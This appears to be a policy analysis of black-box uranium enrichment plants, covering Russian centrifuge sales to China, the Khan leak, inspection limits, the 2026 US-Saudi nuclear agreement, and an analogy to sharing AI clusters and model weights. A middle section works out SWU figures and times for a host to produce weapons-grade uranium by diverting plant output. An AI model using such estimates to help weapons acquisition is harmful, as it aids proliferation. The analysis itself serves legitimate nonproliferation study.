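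In 2000 Russian security officers in the Urals arrested a Chinese national who was buying centrifuge documents and equipment from enrichment workers. Bukharin does not say who had sent the buyer. If it was someone in the Chinese centrifuge programme, its staff had not learned everything they wanted to know from three years of running Russian machines.

Lewis and Zhang also tried to judge how good the Chinese machines were by dividing each plant's capacity by its floor space. In 2013 Lewis found 13 to 14 SWU per square metre in the Chinese plants, about 20 in the first three Russian-supplied ones and 28 in the newest. He concluded that the Chinese had not yet caught up with the Russians.

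Zhang did a similar calculation two years later and found that the Chinese plants averaged about 28 SWU per square metre, more than the first three Russian-supplied ones. Zhang and Lewis agreed on the capacity of the Lanzhou demonstration plant, but Zhang measured less than half the floor space. They agreed on the floor space of the new Hanzhong plant, but Lewis put its capacity at 250,000 SWU and Zhang at 1.2 million. World Nuclear News' *China launches new uranium enrichment centrifuges* also gives 1.2 million. Zhang's figures are probably better because he had Chinese sources, though some of them worked for CNNC and had reason to praise its machines.

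If Zhang is right, China improved on the Russian machines it had and did not just copy them. He estimates that the Chinese machine's output is about 40% above that of the Russian sixth generation. Russia's seventh generation was 28% better than its sixth and the eighth 68% better, but neither reached China before 2009, when CNNC was already building its demonstration plant. Zhang's estimate relies on floor space, which is a crude measure because an operator can also raise the figure by packing machines more tightly. Even if the Chinese machine is better, it may have started as a copy.

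Albalawi, who cites both analysts, wrote in 2026 that it is unclear how much the Russian technology informed China's own, which is a fair reading of the public evidence. The Russian plants probably helped, at least by giving China trained operators and a reliable machine to compare with its own. But nobody outside China can say how long the Chinese programme would have taken without the Russian plants.

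Russia kept selling even as its customer became a competitor. In May 2008, almost a year after CNNC started building its demonstration plant, Russia agreed to supply a fourth plant, this time with seventh- and eighth-generation machines. When the general director of Tenex toured the finished plant, he praised the design and technical solutions that the Russians had worked out with "our Chinese comrades". He was probably being polite about the plant's layout, but a supplier that designs a plant with its customer keeps little of it secret from them.

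It was the last plant under the two countries' agreements. CNNC completed two more large centrifuge plants in 2023, according to *China started operation of two new enrichment plants in 2023* (Zhang, 2023). *China's Uranium Enrichment* (Zhang, 2025) describes a significant recent expansion of capacity using Chinese technology.

### A. Q. Khan and the leak from inside Urenco

The most damaging leak of centrifuge know-how came from the supplier's side, not from a customer's plant. In the 1970s Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, he copied Urenco's centrifuge designs and took them home. He used the designs and his business contacts in Europe to build the plant that enriched uranium for Pakistan's first bomb. He later sold old parts and drawings to Iran and Libya.

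A black box would not have stopped Khan, who worked where the designs were and could learn what he needed without opening a machine. He also learned which European companies could supply a centrifuge programme. Sealing the machines in a foreign plant does not protect the supplier's own offices and workshops. Formal secrecy also failed, although the National Security Archive reports that an understanding on keeping the technology secret had been in effect since 1960.

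### Drawings without teachers

Some of Khan's customers did not succeed, and their difficulties support the view that withholding know-how works. Much of a skilled trade is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people learn by practice or by working beside someone who already has it. A drawing gives a part's dimensions, but it may not show which small defect will destroy the part at full speed, and a state without teachers has to learn this by breaking machines.

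Iran received drawings and components in 1987 but did not test its first complete cascade until April 2006, according to Physics Today. It suspended enrichment for part of that time, but only from late 2003. Iraq also started a secret programme in 1987 and floundered until several disaffected German engineers came to help. It then built and tested a modified version of an old Urenco design before the Gulf War of January 1991. According to *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges by themselves and depended on illicit or questionable purchases abroad.

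The career of the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe shows that one person can carry centrifuge know-how from one country to another. As a prisoner in the Soviet Union, Zippe helped develop a simple and reliable centrifuge. After his release in 1956, the US Atomic Energy Commission brought him to the University of Virginia to reproduce it. He did so in a small laboratory between 1958 and 1960, and his work led to new centrifuges in the United States and in the countries that later founded Urenco. The Soviet Union had itself gained know-how from captured German scientists. Some analysts think their help with centrifuges and other nuclear work sped up the Soviet weapons effort by five to ten years, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*.

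### Kemp's case that secrecy no longer works

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks technology controls are no longer effective. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all states could make the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials, as ordinary manufacturing tools have improved since then. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says he studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He concluded that the technical barrier had disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s.

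According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp thinks it is "misguided" to believe that most countries need imported equipment to develop nuclear weapons. He would rather governments address the reasons states want the bomb, such as fear of their neighbours or a wish for status.

Kemp attributes the failures of Libya, and possibly Iraq, to not knowing how to manage a research programme. On his account, slow progress despite good drawings is a sign of bad management rather than a lack of teachers. He concedes that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse, so controls still have some effect on badly run programmes.

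His history includes one quick success, by the American contractor Union Carbide, which took up the Soviet design around 1960 with a team of no more than 15 people. Within 15 months, the team had learned to make every component and was running a cascade. But Zippe had just reproduced the design in Virginia, and Union Carbide was an experienced nuclear company, so this is weak evidence of what a state starting alone could do.

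The number of countries with centrifuges also needs careful interpretation. In a passage reprinted in Restricted Data's *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), Kemp writes that at least twenty countries have "built or acquired" the technology, but those that acquired it from others are not evidence that a state can succeed unaided. MIT News reports that more than a dozen developed it independently, though its examples include Italy and Sweden, which were already industrial countries.

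A state that buys parts abroad may still have been able to make the machine itself. A government in a hurry will buy a part when it can, even if its own engineers could have made it in another year or two.

The dispute dates back to 1945, when, according to Glaser, President Truman doubted that any other country could bring together the scientists and industry that the Manhattan Project had needed. The project's leading scientists replied in a report the next year that competent scientists throughout the world already knew the main findings. Peter Jenkins praises Kemp's article in LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* but doubts that one article will settle the question.

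### Basic and commercial centrifuges

The two sides disagree partly because they have different machines in mind. Kemp is writing about a simple centrifuge that is good enough to enrich uranium for a few bombs. It can be slow, expensive and unreliable, because a government that wants a bomb does not have to compete on price. Urenco and Russia sell machines that must run for years at a cost that utilities will pay. A state may be able to make the simple centrifuge and still be decades away from making a commercial one.

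China was apparently in this position in the 1980s. It had developed a centrifuge from published material and made a little low-enriched uranium, but it still had to buy Russian machines to fuel its power reactors. Areva was in a similar position when it bought into ETC instead of developing its own machine.

In 1964, Union Carbide estimated how long different countries would need to build a centrifuge plant for weapons, with and without technical knowledge of American work. An advanced industrial country would need about 8 years on its own, but only 5 with some of that knowledge. A country with limited industry would need about 9 years, or 7 with such knowledge. A country with almost no industry could not do it alone, but might manage in 9 years with foreign advisers, imported equipment and knowledge of American work. Kemp would say that better tools have since made these forecasts obsolete.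 But they suggest that withholding know-how only delays industrial countries, while the least developed countries may need foreign advisers to succeed at all.

Several states have built basic centrifuges without a supplier's consent, so secrecy does not reliably stop a determined state. Withholding know-how still has some value, since companies and governments have paid large sums for machines they could not yet make well themselves.

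No newcomer has hosted a black-box plant, so it is unclear how much one would learn from it. China already had nuclear weapons and decades of centrifuge research when the Russian machines arrived, so it could use small clues that would mean little to a beginner. A beginner would probably learn less from the machines and gain more from hiring people who had built them. A supplier could ask such a host to promise not to make centrifuge parts without the supplier's consent, as Albalawi suggests. If the host broke the promise, the supplier could stop deliveries and maintenance, but this threat would only work until the host could make its own machines.

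## Misuse, seizure and inspection of a black-box plant

A host that never learns how to make a centrifuge can still use the ones it has. The casing hides the design, but uranium enters and leaves the machines through ordinary pipes, which anyone in control of the building can reach and alter. A government could seize the plant, or quietly change what it produces, without opening any of the machines.

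### How quickly a plant could produce weapons uranium

Take a plant with a capacity of 1 million SWU a year, enough for about seven large reactors by Holdren's figures. Its host wants 25 kg of uranium at 90%, roughly the amount for one weapon. With natural feed at 0.711% and tails at 0.3%, the host needs

F = 25 × (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 5,456 kg

of natural uranium, of which 5,431 kg ends up as tails. The value function comes to 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so:

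SWU = (25 × 1.758) + (5,431 × 5.771) − (5,456 × 4.869) ≈ 4,800

At a capacity of 1 million SWU a year, or about 114 SWU an hour, the plant would finish the work in about 42 hours.

The host could save time by starting with uranium that the plant had already enriched for reactors. The table repeats the calculation for three starting materials, with the same tails assay. Its last column is for a small hidden plant of 5,000 SWU a year, which would need about 2,000 centrifuges like the first ones Russia sold to China.

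| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work | Time at 1 million SWU a year | Time at 5,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,460 kg | 4,820 SWU | 42 hours | 352 days |
| 5% uranium-235 | 477 kg | 1,390 SWU | 12 hours | 101 days |
| Just under 20% | 114 kg | 460 SWU | 4 hours | 34 days |

A presentation from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, gives the same 5,000 SWU a year as a rule of thumb for the capacity needed to enrich natural uranium to 90%. A host could leave the black-box plant running normally and divert some of its product to the hidden plant. If the hidden plant started with uranium already enriched to 20%, it could make the material for one weapon in about five weeks, compared with a year if it started with natural uranium.

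These times are lower bounds, because a plant built for reactor fuel cannot make weapons uranium at full efficiency. Its cascades have too few stages to reach 90% in one pass. The operator would have to reconnect them or pass the uranium through several times, and both methods waste capacity. Some machines would probably fail during the change. Highly enriched uranium can also start an accidental chain reaction in vessels that are safe for reactor fuel, so the staff would have to handle it in small amounts. The plant would settle quickly after the change, since it holds little uranium at any moment. The host would still have to turn the enriched gas into metal and build a weapon, but it could prepare for those steps in advance.

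Even if these difficulties made the work ten times slower, the host would have its 25 kg in about 18 days. A host that wanted to attract less attention could use a twentieth of the plant and finish in about five weeks at nominal capacity.

### What could stop the host

Sealed casings do not stop a state from using centrifuges to make weapons material. Richard Nephew, a former American deputy envoy for Iran, favours black boxes but accepts this limit. In *Parsing Trump's Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia* (2026), he writes that a state that wants a bomb from a power reactor needs other facilities to extract the weapons material, while centrifuges "can be immediately turned to producing nuclear weapons material".

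Locked controls are more useful. A supplier can restrict access to the software that runs the cascades and program it to shut them down when the settings leave the permitted range. This would stop a few employees from making a change overnight. But a government that holds the building can bring in its own engineers and replace the control system, although it may wreck some machines while it learns.

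A crew employed by the supplier is probably the best defence against secret misuse, because the host would have to deceive the people at the control panels or persuade them to take part. Using one also denies local staff the operating experience that Chinese workers gained at the Russian-supplied plants. The host government can still expel the crew in a day, or keep it from leaving, but none of its own people would have run the plant, and learning to run it could take them much longer than the enrichment itself.

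Withholding spare parts would work too slowly to prevent a first bomb, because centrifuges need no maintenance for years and the plant would lose capacity only gradually. Keeping little uranium on site would not help much either. A standard cylinder of reactor-grade product holds about 1.5 tonnes of uranium, enough starting material for three batches of 25 kg. Even if the supplier shipped the cylinders out promptly, the plant in the example makes 477 kg of 5% uranium, enough for one batch, in about 30 hours.

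The effect of treaty penalties depends on whether the host fears them. American nuclear cooperation agreements let the United States demand its equipment back if the partner explodes a nuclear device or breaks its inspection agreement with the IAEA. In the Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean*, a collection of comments by Columbia University scholars, one contributor calls it unrealistic to expect a violator to hand anything back. Nobody could dismantle a working plant without the host's cooperation. Another contributor lists further penalties, including American sanctions and a referral to the UN Security Council, but is unsure whether losing American technology would be enough to deter Saudi Arabia. Penalties may influence a government that is still deciding whether to build a bomb, but they do little once it has the plant and wants a bomb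 quickly.

Some proposals would have the supplier disable the machines. A 2006 post on Arms Control Wonk, written during the dispute over Iran's plant at Natanz, mocked self-destruct devices. It suggested that removing some of the earth above the plant might be simpler, because an air strike could then reach it, but it did not work out the engineering.

A disabling device would also be hard to sell. States want their own enrichment plants largely because they distrust foreign suppliers, and this device would let a foreign government disable the plant. A false alarm could destroy machines worth billions. The host would also have decades to look for ways to disarm the device on its own territory. A supplier could perhaps make the device hard to remove, but it probably could not also convince the host that its fuel supply was secure.

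### Inspecting a plant whose design is secret

Since a determined government could get past most of these defences, much depends on how early the IAEA's inspectors notice. The Los Alamos presentation lists three problems they face: the operator may divert declared uranium, use the declared plant to make undeclared material, or have further enrichment capacity elsewhere. Inspectors can investigate all three without knowing how a rotor works.

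For declared uranium, inspectors weigh the cylinders, take samples and check that feed equals product plus tails. But in a large plant, even a small percentage error can be a lot of uranium. A plant of 1 million SWU a year making 5% enriched uranium with 0.3% tails takes in nearly 1,600 tonnes of natural uranium a year. An error of 0.2% in measuring the feed would be about 3 tonnes, more than half of what the host needs to make 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. And if the operator brings in undeclared uranium and takes all of it out again, the declared balance will still be correct. Inspectors therefore also have to see the cascades.

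The companies that made centrifuges worried that inspectors in the cascade halls would learn their secrets. The Hexapartite Safeguards Project settled the terms of access between 1980 and 1983. Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia took part, along with the IAEA and the European inspectorate Euratom. They agreed to allow inspectors a limited number of short, unannounced visits to the halls, with 4 to 12 a year at a plant with a capacity of up to 1 million SWU a year. The operator must let inspectors in within two hours of a request, which leaves enough time to cover anything secret but not to rebuild a cascade.

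Inside the plant, inspectors look mainly at the pipes between the machines. They check for connections missing from the declared layout, and they can measure the enrichment of the gas from outside a pipe. Since the mid-1990s they have also wiped surfaces to collect dust. Even months later, a few particles of highly enriched uranium could reveal that the plant had produced some.

The gaps between inspections are long compared with the time a host would need to misuse the plant. If inspections happen at random, 12 a year give about a 50% chance of one in any particular three weeks, and 4 a year give about 20%. Dust samples might reveal the misuse afterwards, but by then the host could have the material.

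Plants with Russian centrifuges needed their own inspection approach because the machines are small and stand in stacks, so an inspector walking through the hall probably sees less of the piping. In the Tripartite Enrichment Project of the 1990s, Russia, China and the IAEA considered using more instruments inside the cascade hall. The project is evidence that a supplier, a host and inspectors can agree on how to check a black-box plant. It was a weak test of whether the checks would catch cheating, because China already had nuclear weapons, accepted the inspections voluntarily and could enrich uranium for weapons elsewhere.

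Instruments could monitor the plant between inspectors' visits. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, Lakis, Cattaneo and other researchers designed two devices that fit on the outside of a pipe and measure the pressure and flow of the gas inside. Inspectors could install them without cutting into the plant and receive the readings directly. *Proposal for Monitoring Within the Centrifuge Cascades of Uranium Enrichment Facilities* (Farrar, 2017) suggests placing monitoring equipment inside the cascades. With continuous readings of flow and enrichment, inspectors could calculate how much separative work the plant was doing without opening a centrifuge. The supplier would have to accept that the same readings reveal how well its machines perform.

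There is a limit to how much the supplier can hide from inspectors. *Safeguards Approaches for Black Box Processes or Facilities* (2013), a study from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, considered plants where a state or operator keeps inspectors out of some areas or the whole facility. It found that how to safeguard such a plant depends on the type of process, the layout, the limits on access and the restrictions on design information. The supplier and the IAEA therefore have to agree on what will be concealed before anyone builds the plant.

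### The American agreement with Saudi Arabia

The first serious plan to build a black-box plant in a non-nuclear-weapon state that did not help develop the machines is for Saudi Arabia. The American energy secretary signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the kingdom on 20 July 2026, and the Saudi energy minister signed it on 22 July, the day the Department of Energy announced it in *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Americans call it a 123 agreement, after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that sets the terms for such cooperation.

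According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the Biden administration had already included some form of enrichment in Saudi Arabia in its own offer, which depended on the kingdom recognising Israel. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Mirage* discusses earlier reports of such a plant and argues that someone other than the host would need to control it as well as monitor it.

The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that opposes the deal, analysed the agreement's text after the administration sent it to Congress. The text provides for a two-year joint study of enrichment in both countries, starting when the agreement takes effect, but does not authorise a plant. Uranium covered by the agreement may be enriched only if both governments then agree in writing. They would have to negotiate separate arrangements for any transfer of technology, and in the meantime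 any development or demonstration connected with the study would take place only in the United States.

The text limits any plant using American technology to 5% uranium-235. A second joint study could open the way to 20%, the level some research reactors and planned advanced reactors use. That would be a large concession, because a host would need only a third as much work to reach 90% from 20% as from 5%. One of the Columbia contributors calls the move to 20% dangerous because a hidden plant could use diverted material.

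The black-box plan is known from press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported that the plant would stand in Saudi Arabia and that American companies would run it, according to the Atlantic Council's *Experts react*. It also reported that if the study recommended against such a plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment by itself or with another supplier after ten years. The agreement came with two classified side letters, which the Arms Control Association thinks may contain the details. Another Columbia contributor notes that the text states definitely that no sensitive enrichment information would be transferred, but does not explain technically how the black box would work.

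It is also unclear whose centrifuges the plant would use. The machines at Eunice and those planned for Oak Ridge are European, and Saudi Arabia is not a party to the 1992 agreement that restricts where the Eunice technology may go. An American-run plant with European machines would therefore need European consent. The obvious alternative is the Centrus centrifuge, but Centrus expects no new capacity before 2029. The study may also consider technologies that need further development, so the two governments may be planning a black box for a machine that is not yet commercially available.

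The economic case for a Saudi enrichment plant looks weak for now. A 2022 report by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency called the country's uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine. The two large reactors it plans at Duwaiheen would need about 290,000 SWU a year by Holdren's figures, a tiny fraction of Urenco's capacity. But a plant sized to supply them could in theory do the enrichment work for 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in six days.

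### Inspections without an Additional Protocol

Saudi Arabia has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which covers its declared nuclear material. The United States used to insist that Saudi Arabia also accept the Additional Protocol, which is in force in 144 states. The protocol lets inspectors visit places where a state has declared no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, and follow up signs of secret activity. Saudi Arabia refused, and the Trump administration dropped the demand.

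Instead, the two governments negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out if its board approves. Saudi Arabia would have to describe the buildings at "covered sites", where it cooperates with the United States, and report its relevant imports. Inspectors could visit these sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already there. Anything Saudi Arabia did alone, or with another country, could fall outside the arrangement. The Arms Control Association, in a brief of 30 November 2026 urging senators to block the deal, adds that inspectors could neither visit centrifuge research sites that use no uranium nor sample air and soil over a wide area.

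Experts disagree on how much this matters. One Columbia contributor thinks the bilateral agreement contains the core of the Additional Protocol, while another fears that the lack of access to undeclared sites could be a "fatal flaw". Both have a point, because they are considering different dangers. Inspectors could check the black-box plant itself fairly well, since ordinary safeguards allow Hexapartite visits and the bilateral agreement adds more. A small hidden plant would be much harder to find, and the table above shows how little time it would need if it used material from the declared plant.

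The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines call for a recipient to have an Additional Protocol before any enrichment transfer. Until it does, the guidelines allow suitable safeguards worked out with the IAEA, including a regional accounting arrangement that the IAEA's board has approved. The United States might argue that the bilateral agreement meets this condition, but the Arms Control Association notes that the administration's unclassified assessment for Congress does not discuss the conflict with the guidelines.

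### Leaks, seizure and war

Critics doubt that the black box would keep the technology secret. The Arms Control Association expects leaks through the joint study, the Saudi regulator's questions, and the information Saudi Arabia must give the IAEA. These routes exist at every black-box plant, but the American experience suggests that a supplier can keep the information passing through them fairly limited. The study may be the greatest risk because it takes place before the governments have agreed on detailed rules and because its purpose is to compare technologies.

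Seizure is the stronger objection. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible", and in 2022 the Saudi foreign minister said that in that case "all bets are off". The administration's assessment calls the crown prince's statements concerning but notes that Saudi Arabia has repeatedly reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. There is no evidence that the kingdom has broken that treaty. But these statements describe circumstances in which a government might take over a plant, and the black-box design does not address that risk.

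An article in the Washington Examiner (2026) compares the danger to Saudi Arabia's takeover of the American-owned oil company Aramco in 1980. It warns that a future president might have to consider military action to stop Saudi Arabia from using the plant for weapons. The comparison is loose, because Saudi Arabia bought out Aramco's American owners in stages and kept working with them. The Aramco case still shows that a host can take control of a foreign company without breaking with its home government, which might make a violent response harder to justify.

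Others could also attack the plant. Nephew points out that Israel bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025. He sees a greater risk of conflict if Saudi Arabia gets enrichment without normal relations with Israel. A Columbia contributor writes that the Gulf states have received most of Iran's retaliation against the United States. An American-run plant would be an obvious target in another round of fighting. The crew might have to leave during the fighting, which would leave the host alone with the machines.

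The agreement may also change what other states ask for. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in its 2009 agreement with the United States, but it may seek new terms if a neighbour gets better ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) raises this possibility and notes that the United States has already signalled that it is open to enrichment in South Korea. In *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*, Mintz and Sharp (2026) see a tension between tolerating enrichment in some countries and being ready to use force against it in Iran. Nephew asks how the United States would react if China supplied a plant to Cuba on similar terms.

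### The case for approval with conditions

Supporters of conditional approval do not expect Saudi Arabia to give up its interest in enrichment if the United States refuses to help. JINSA's *Trump Risks Aiding and Abetting a Nuclear Arms Race*, which opposes the deal, reports that the nuclear analyst David Albright thinks American cooperation might be better than a Saudi programme with a partner such as Pakistan. On this view, a deal that gives Washington significant leverage over Saudi enrichment may be the least bad outcome.

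The Arms Control Association replies that Saudi Arabia is less likely to get enrichment technology from another supplier than it might seem. Russia and China have not supplied it to Saudi Arabia, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines discourage them from doing so, and both would rather sell fuel for the reactors they build. This is a good argument about Russia and China, but it does not cover Pakistan, which is outside the group and has its own centrifuges.

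The agreement also appears to commit Saudi Arabia to American partners. One Columbia contributor considers this its most valuable promise, because it would rule out less careful suppliers. Another concludes that the United States has an effective veto over enrichment. But the published text allows the two governments to approve other suppliers, and according to the Arms Control Association, reporting on one side letter suggests that Saudi Arabia may turn to foreign companies that offer better terms. The veto also looks weaker if Saudi Arabia really can proceed without the United States after ten years.

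Nephew would tie inspections to what Saudi Arabia builds. If the country forgoes enrichment, the United States could accept the lighter inspections and also black-box the reactor components. If it insists on enrichment, he argues, it should accept the Additional Protocol or a regional inspectorate that gives its neighbours similar confidence. He would still black-box the centrifuges, but combine this with inspections and published technical data.

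This is a sensible division, since a sealed reactor component and a sealed centrifuge pose very different risks. It would help most against a hidden plant, but it would not stop an open seizure, which even the best inspectors can only report. Anyone who thinks a seizure is likely should prefer to keep the centrifuges out of the country. Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement* had earlier suggested that Saudi Arabia invest in an enrichment plant in the United States. Like the Angarsk centre, this would protect the technology but have a drawback for a partner that does not trust its supplier.

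### The Senate vote of December 2026

The administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August. Under the Atomic Energy Act, it takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress blocks it. On 15 October, Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced a resolution to block it (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). On 1 December, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (Zengerle, 2026) reported that the resolution's sponsors called the pact "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race".

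The Senate vote on Tuesday 8 December was on whether to move forward with the resolution and required a simple majority, according to AP's *Senate vote will test support for Trump's nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), published that day before the result. A majority would not have been enough to stop the agreement, because both houses would have to pass the resolution and then override any veto.

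The agreement had not entered into force by then. The Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), dated 3 December, predicted that it would do so later that month. The agreement's text does not require Saudi Arabia to join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the analysis reported that White House officials still made cooperation conditional on this.

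Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and could make the agreement harder to carry out. Congress could, for example, require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol before receiving American nuclear exports, as it once set conditions on exports to China. If the agreement takes effect in December 2026 and the study starts at once, its two years will end in December 2028. The next president, who takes office a month later, will therefore probably decide whether to build the plant.

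## What partners in an AI cluster would share and what they would be denied

In a black-box enrichment plant, the machine is the secret. The machines in an AI cluster are easier to share, because anyone not excluded by export controls can buy AI chips if they can pay. The cluster's secrets are the training methods and the model weights that training produces. Partners can share a cluster without sharing either, but how well this works depends on what each partner may do with the machines.

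### Chips as centrifuges

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare training an AI model with enriching uranium. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, and their products have both safe and harmful uses. In their diagram, chips correspond to uranium as the scarce input. They correct this in a footnote, because chips are where the process happens. A chip therefore corresponds to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. The footnote's version is more useful for deciding what to share, and the table extends it.

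| Enrichment plant | AI cluster | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | AI chip | Chipmakers sell to many customers, while ETC's governments must agree to every transfer outside their four countries |
| Uranium feed | Training data | Training does not use up the data |
| Separative work (SWU) | Computing operations | No formula gives the work needed for a model of a certain ability |
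| Enriched uranium | Model weights | Anyone with access can copy weights at almost no cost |
| Electricity from the fuel | Answers to queries | Answers reveal something about the model, while electricity reveals nothing about the fuel |
| Centrifuge know-how | Training methods | Methods are code, data and skill, and need no special factory |

Every sale of an AI chip is already a black-box transfer in one respect, because the buyer can own thousands of chips, and even cut one open, without being able to make another. According to Sastry and colleagues, some steps of chipmaking are carried out by a single company, while each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that China had tried and failed for decades to build its own chip supply chain. But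 the difficulty of making chips protects the chipmaker and not the AI developer, since a state that cannot make a chip can still train a model on it, just as a host that cannot make a centrifuge can still enrich uranium.

The products, enriched uranium and model weights, differ even more. A reactor uses up its fuel, so the customer has to keep returning to the enricher. A partner that copies a model's weights can keep using that model without the cluster, because running it takes far less computing power than training it. Sastry and colleagues warn that if weights became public, someone with moderate expertise could bypass the large computing needs of training. They see no obvious nuclear parallel, since information about weapon designs is often not enough to build a weapon. Even if Kemp is right that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge, they would need years to do it, while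 someone with the weights and suitable chips could run the model almost at once.

Copying also defeats the usual method of inspection. If a customer diverts uranium, inspectors can find the gap by weighing cylinders, but a copied file leaves the original where it was. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched to 5% or 90%, but they have no comparable instrument for telling a harmless model from a dangerous one. Regulators instead use the amount of computing that went into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). Training compute is a much rougher guide than the SWU, because a developer with better algorithms gets a better model from the same amount of computing.

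### Four ways to share a cluster

Countries have a financial reason to share. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, point out that the cost of answering queries grows with the number of users in a country, while the cost of training does not. They roughly project that the leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a lower figure for developing a leading model, hundreds of millions of dollars. Abecassis and colleagues also projected that the leading cluster of 2026 would cost $5.7 billion, a little more than Urenco has spent at Eunice. Eunice's centrifuges run for many years, but Belfield expects a joint AI project to decide on a new cluster every one to two years, so its partners would have to keep paying to stay near the front.

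What they get for the money depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | What the partner gets | What it can learn | Closest enrichment case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute quota | A share of the cluster's time for its own work | How to train models of its own, but nothing about the technology holder's | Eurodif, if its shareholders had been free to choose the product |
| Hosted queries | Answers from a model on the technology holder's machines | What the model can do | Angarsk |
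| Sealed weights | A protected copy of the model, running in the partner's data centre | What the model can do, how to operate it, and the weights if the protection fails | The plants in France and New Mexico |
| Joint training | Use of a model that a common body trains and keeps, and perhaps a vote | Whatever its own staff learn inside the common body | Urenco before it moved its know-how to ETC |

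When partners send queries to a hosted model, the technology holder keeps the machines, the weights and the methods. A partner could still train a rival model on the answers (distillation), but its main worry is losing access. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model. According to Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, the government acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and did not seriously consider the effect on allies, who also lost access. A shareholder at Angarsk runs the same risk of being cut off.

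With sealed weights, the partner's data can stay in the country and answers may arrive faster. But the secret is then in the partner's building, as it is at a black-box enrichment plant. A breach would also give away more, because extracted weights are a full working copy of the model, whereas opening a centrifuge reveals the parts but not how to make them. The technology holder's training methods would remain secret, and Gomes points out that being able to run someone else's model does not give a nation the capacity to train one. The thief would therefore get one model, which newer ones will soon overtake, while the Urenco designs that Khan copied in the 1970s stayed useful for decades. The stolen model's short competitive life is some comfort to a company worried about competitors, but less to a government worried that the model is dangerous.

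Joint training puts the know-how and the machines in one organisation, as Urenco did before it sold half of ETC. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, Urenco still owns and operates the plant at Capenhurst in England, although Britain holds only a third of Urenco's shares. A member state could likewise host a cluster without being free to use it as it likes.

### Why a compute quota is easy to grant and hard to limit

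A compute quota protects the technology holder's weights because they don't have to be on the machines while the partner is using them. The partner brings its own code and data, and the technology holder keeps its models on other machines or removes them before the partner's turn.

A customer that sends uranium to be enriched reveals no secrets by doing so, but a partner that trains a model leaves its weights, which it wants to keep secret, on someone else's computers. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a foreign provider could tamper with the model or cut off access, so they want countries to depend as little as possible on rented foreign computers.

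The danger for the technology holder is what the partner can make. Enrichers limit what their customers can order, as the Angarsk centre does with its fuel-only rule. A compute quota is more like letting a shareholder run the cascades for a month each year at any enrichment level it wants. The operator can switch a cluster from one job to another in software, without any re-piping.

Users of public computing centres do build models this way. The BigScience project and its language model BLOOM began on France's Jean Zay cluster. An administrator had invited the company Hugging Face to stress-test the machine, as one of the company's staff recalls in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), and supporters later won more government money for chips. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking pools public supercomputers across European states. Since a 2024 amendment it has also set up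 "AI Factories" that offer capacity for training, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In Britain, Cosine plans to train a model called Lumen Sovereign entirely on the Isambard-AI supercomputer, using computing time awarded by the government, and to have it ready by the end of 2026 (Tech.eu, *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model*, 2026). The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* presents the project as a response to the risk that the Fable 5 shutdown exposed. These governments are supporting their own researchers and companies, so they had no reason to stop users from learning to train models, though a technology holder sharing with a foreign partner might.

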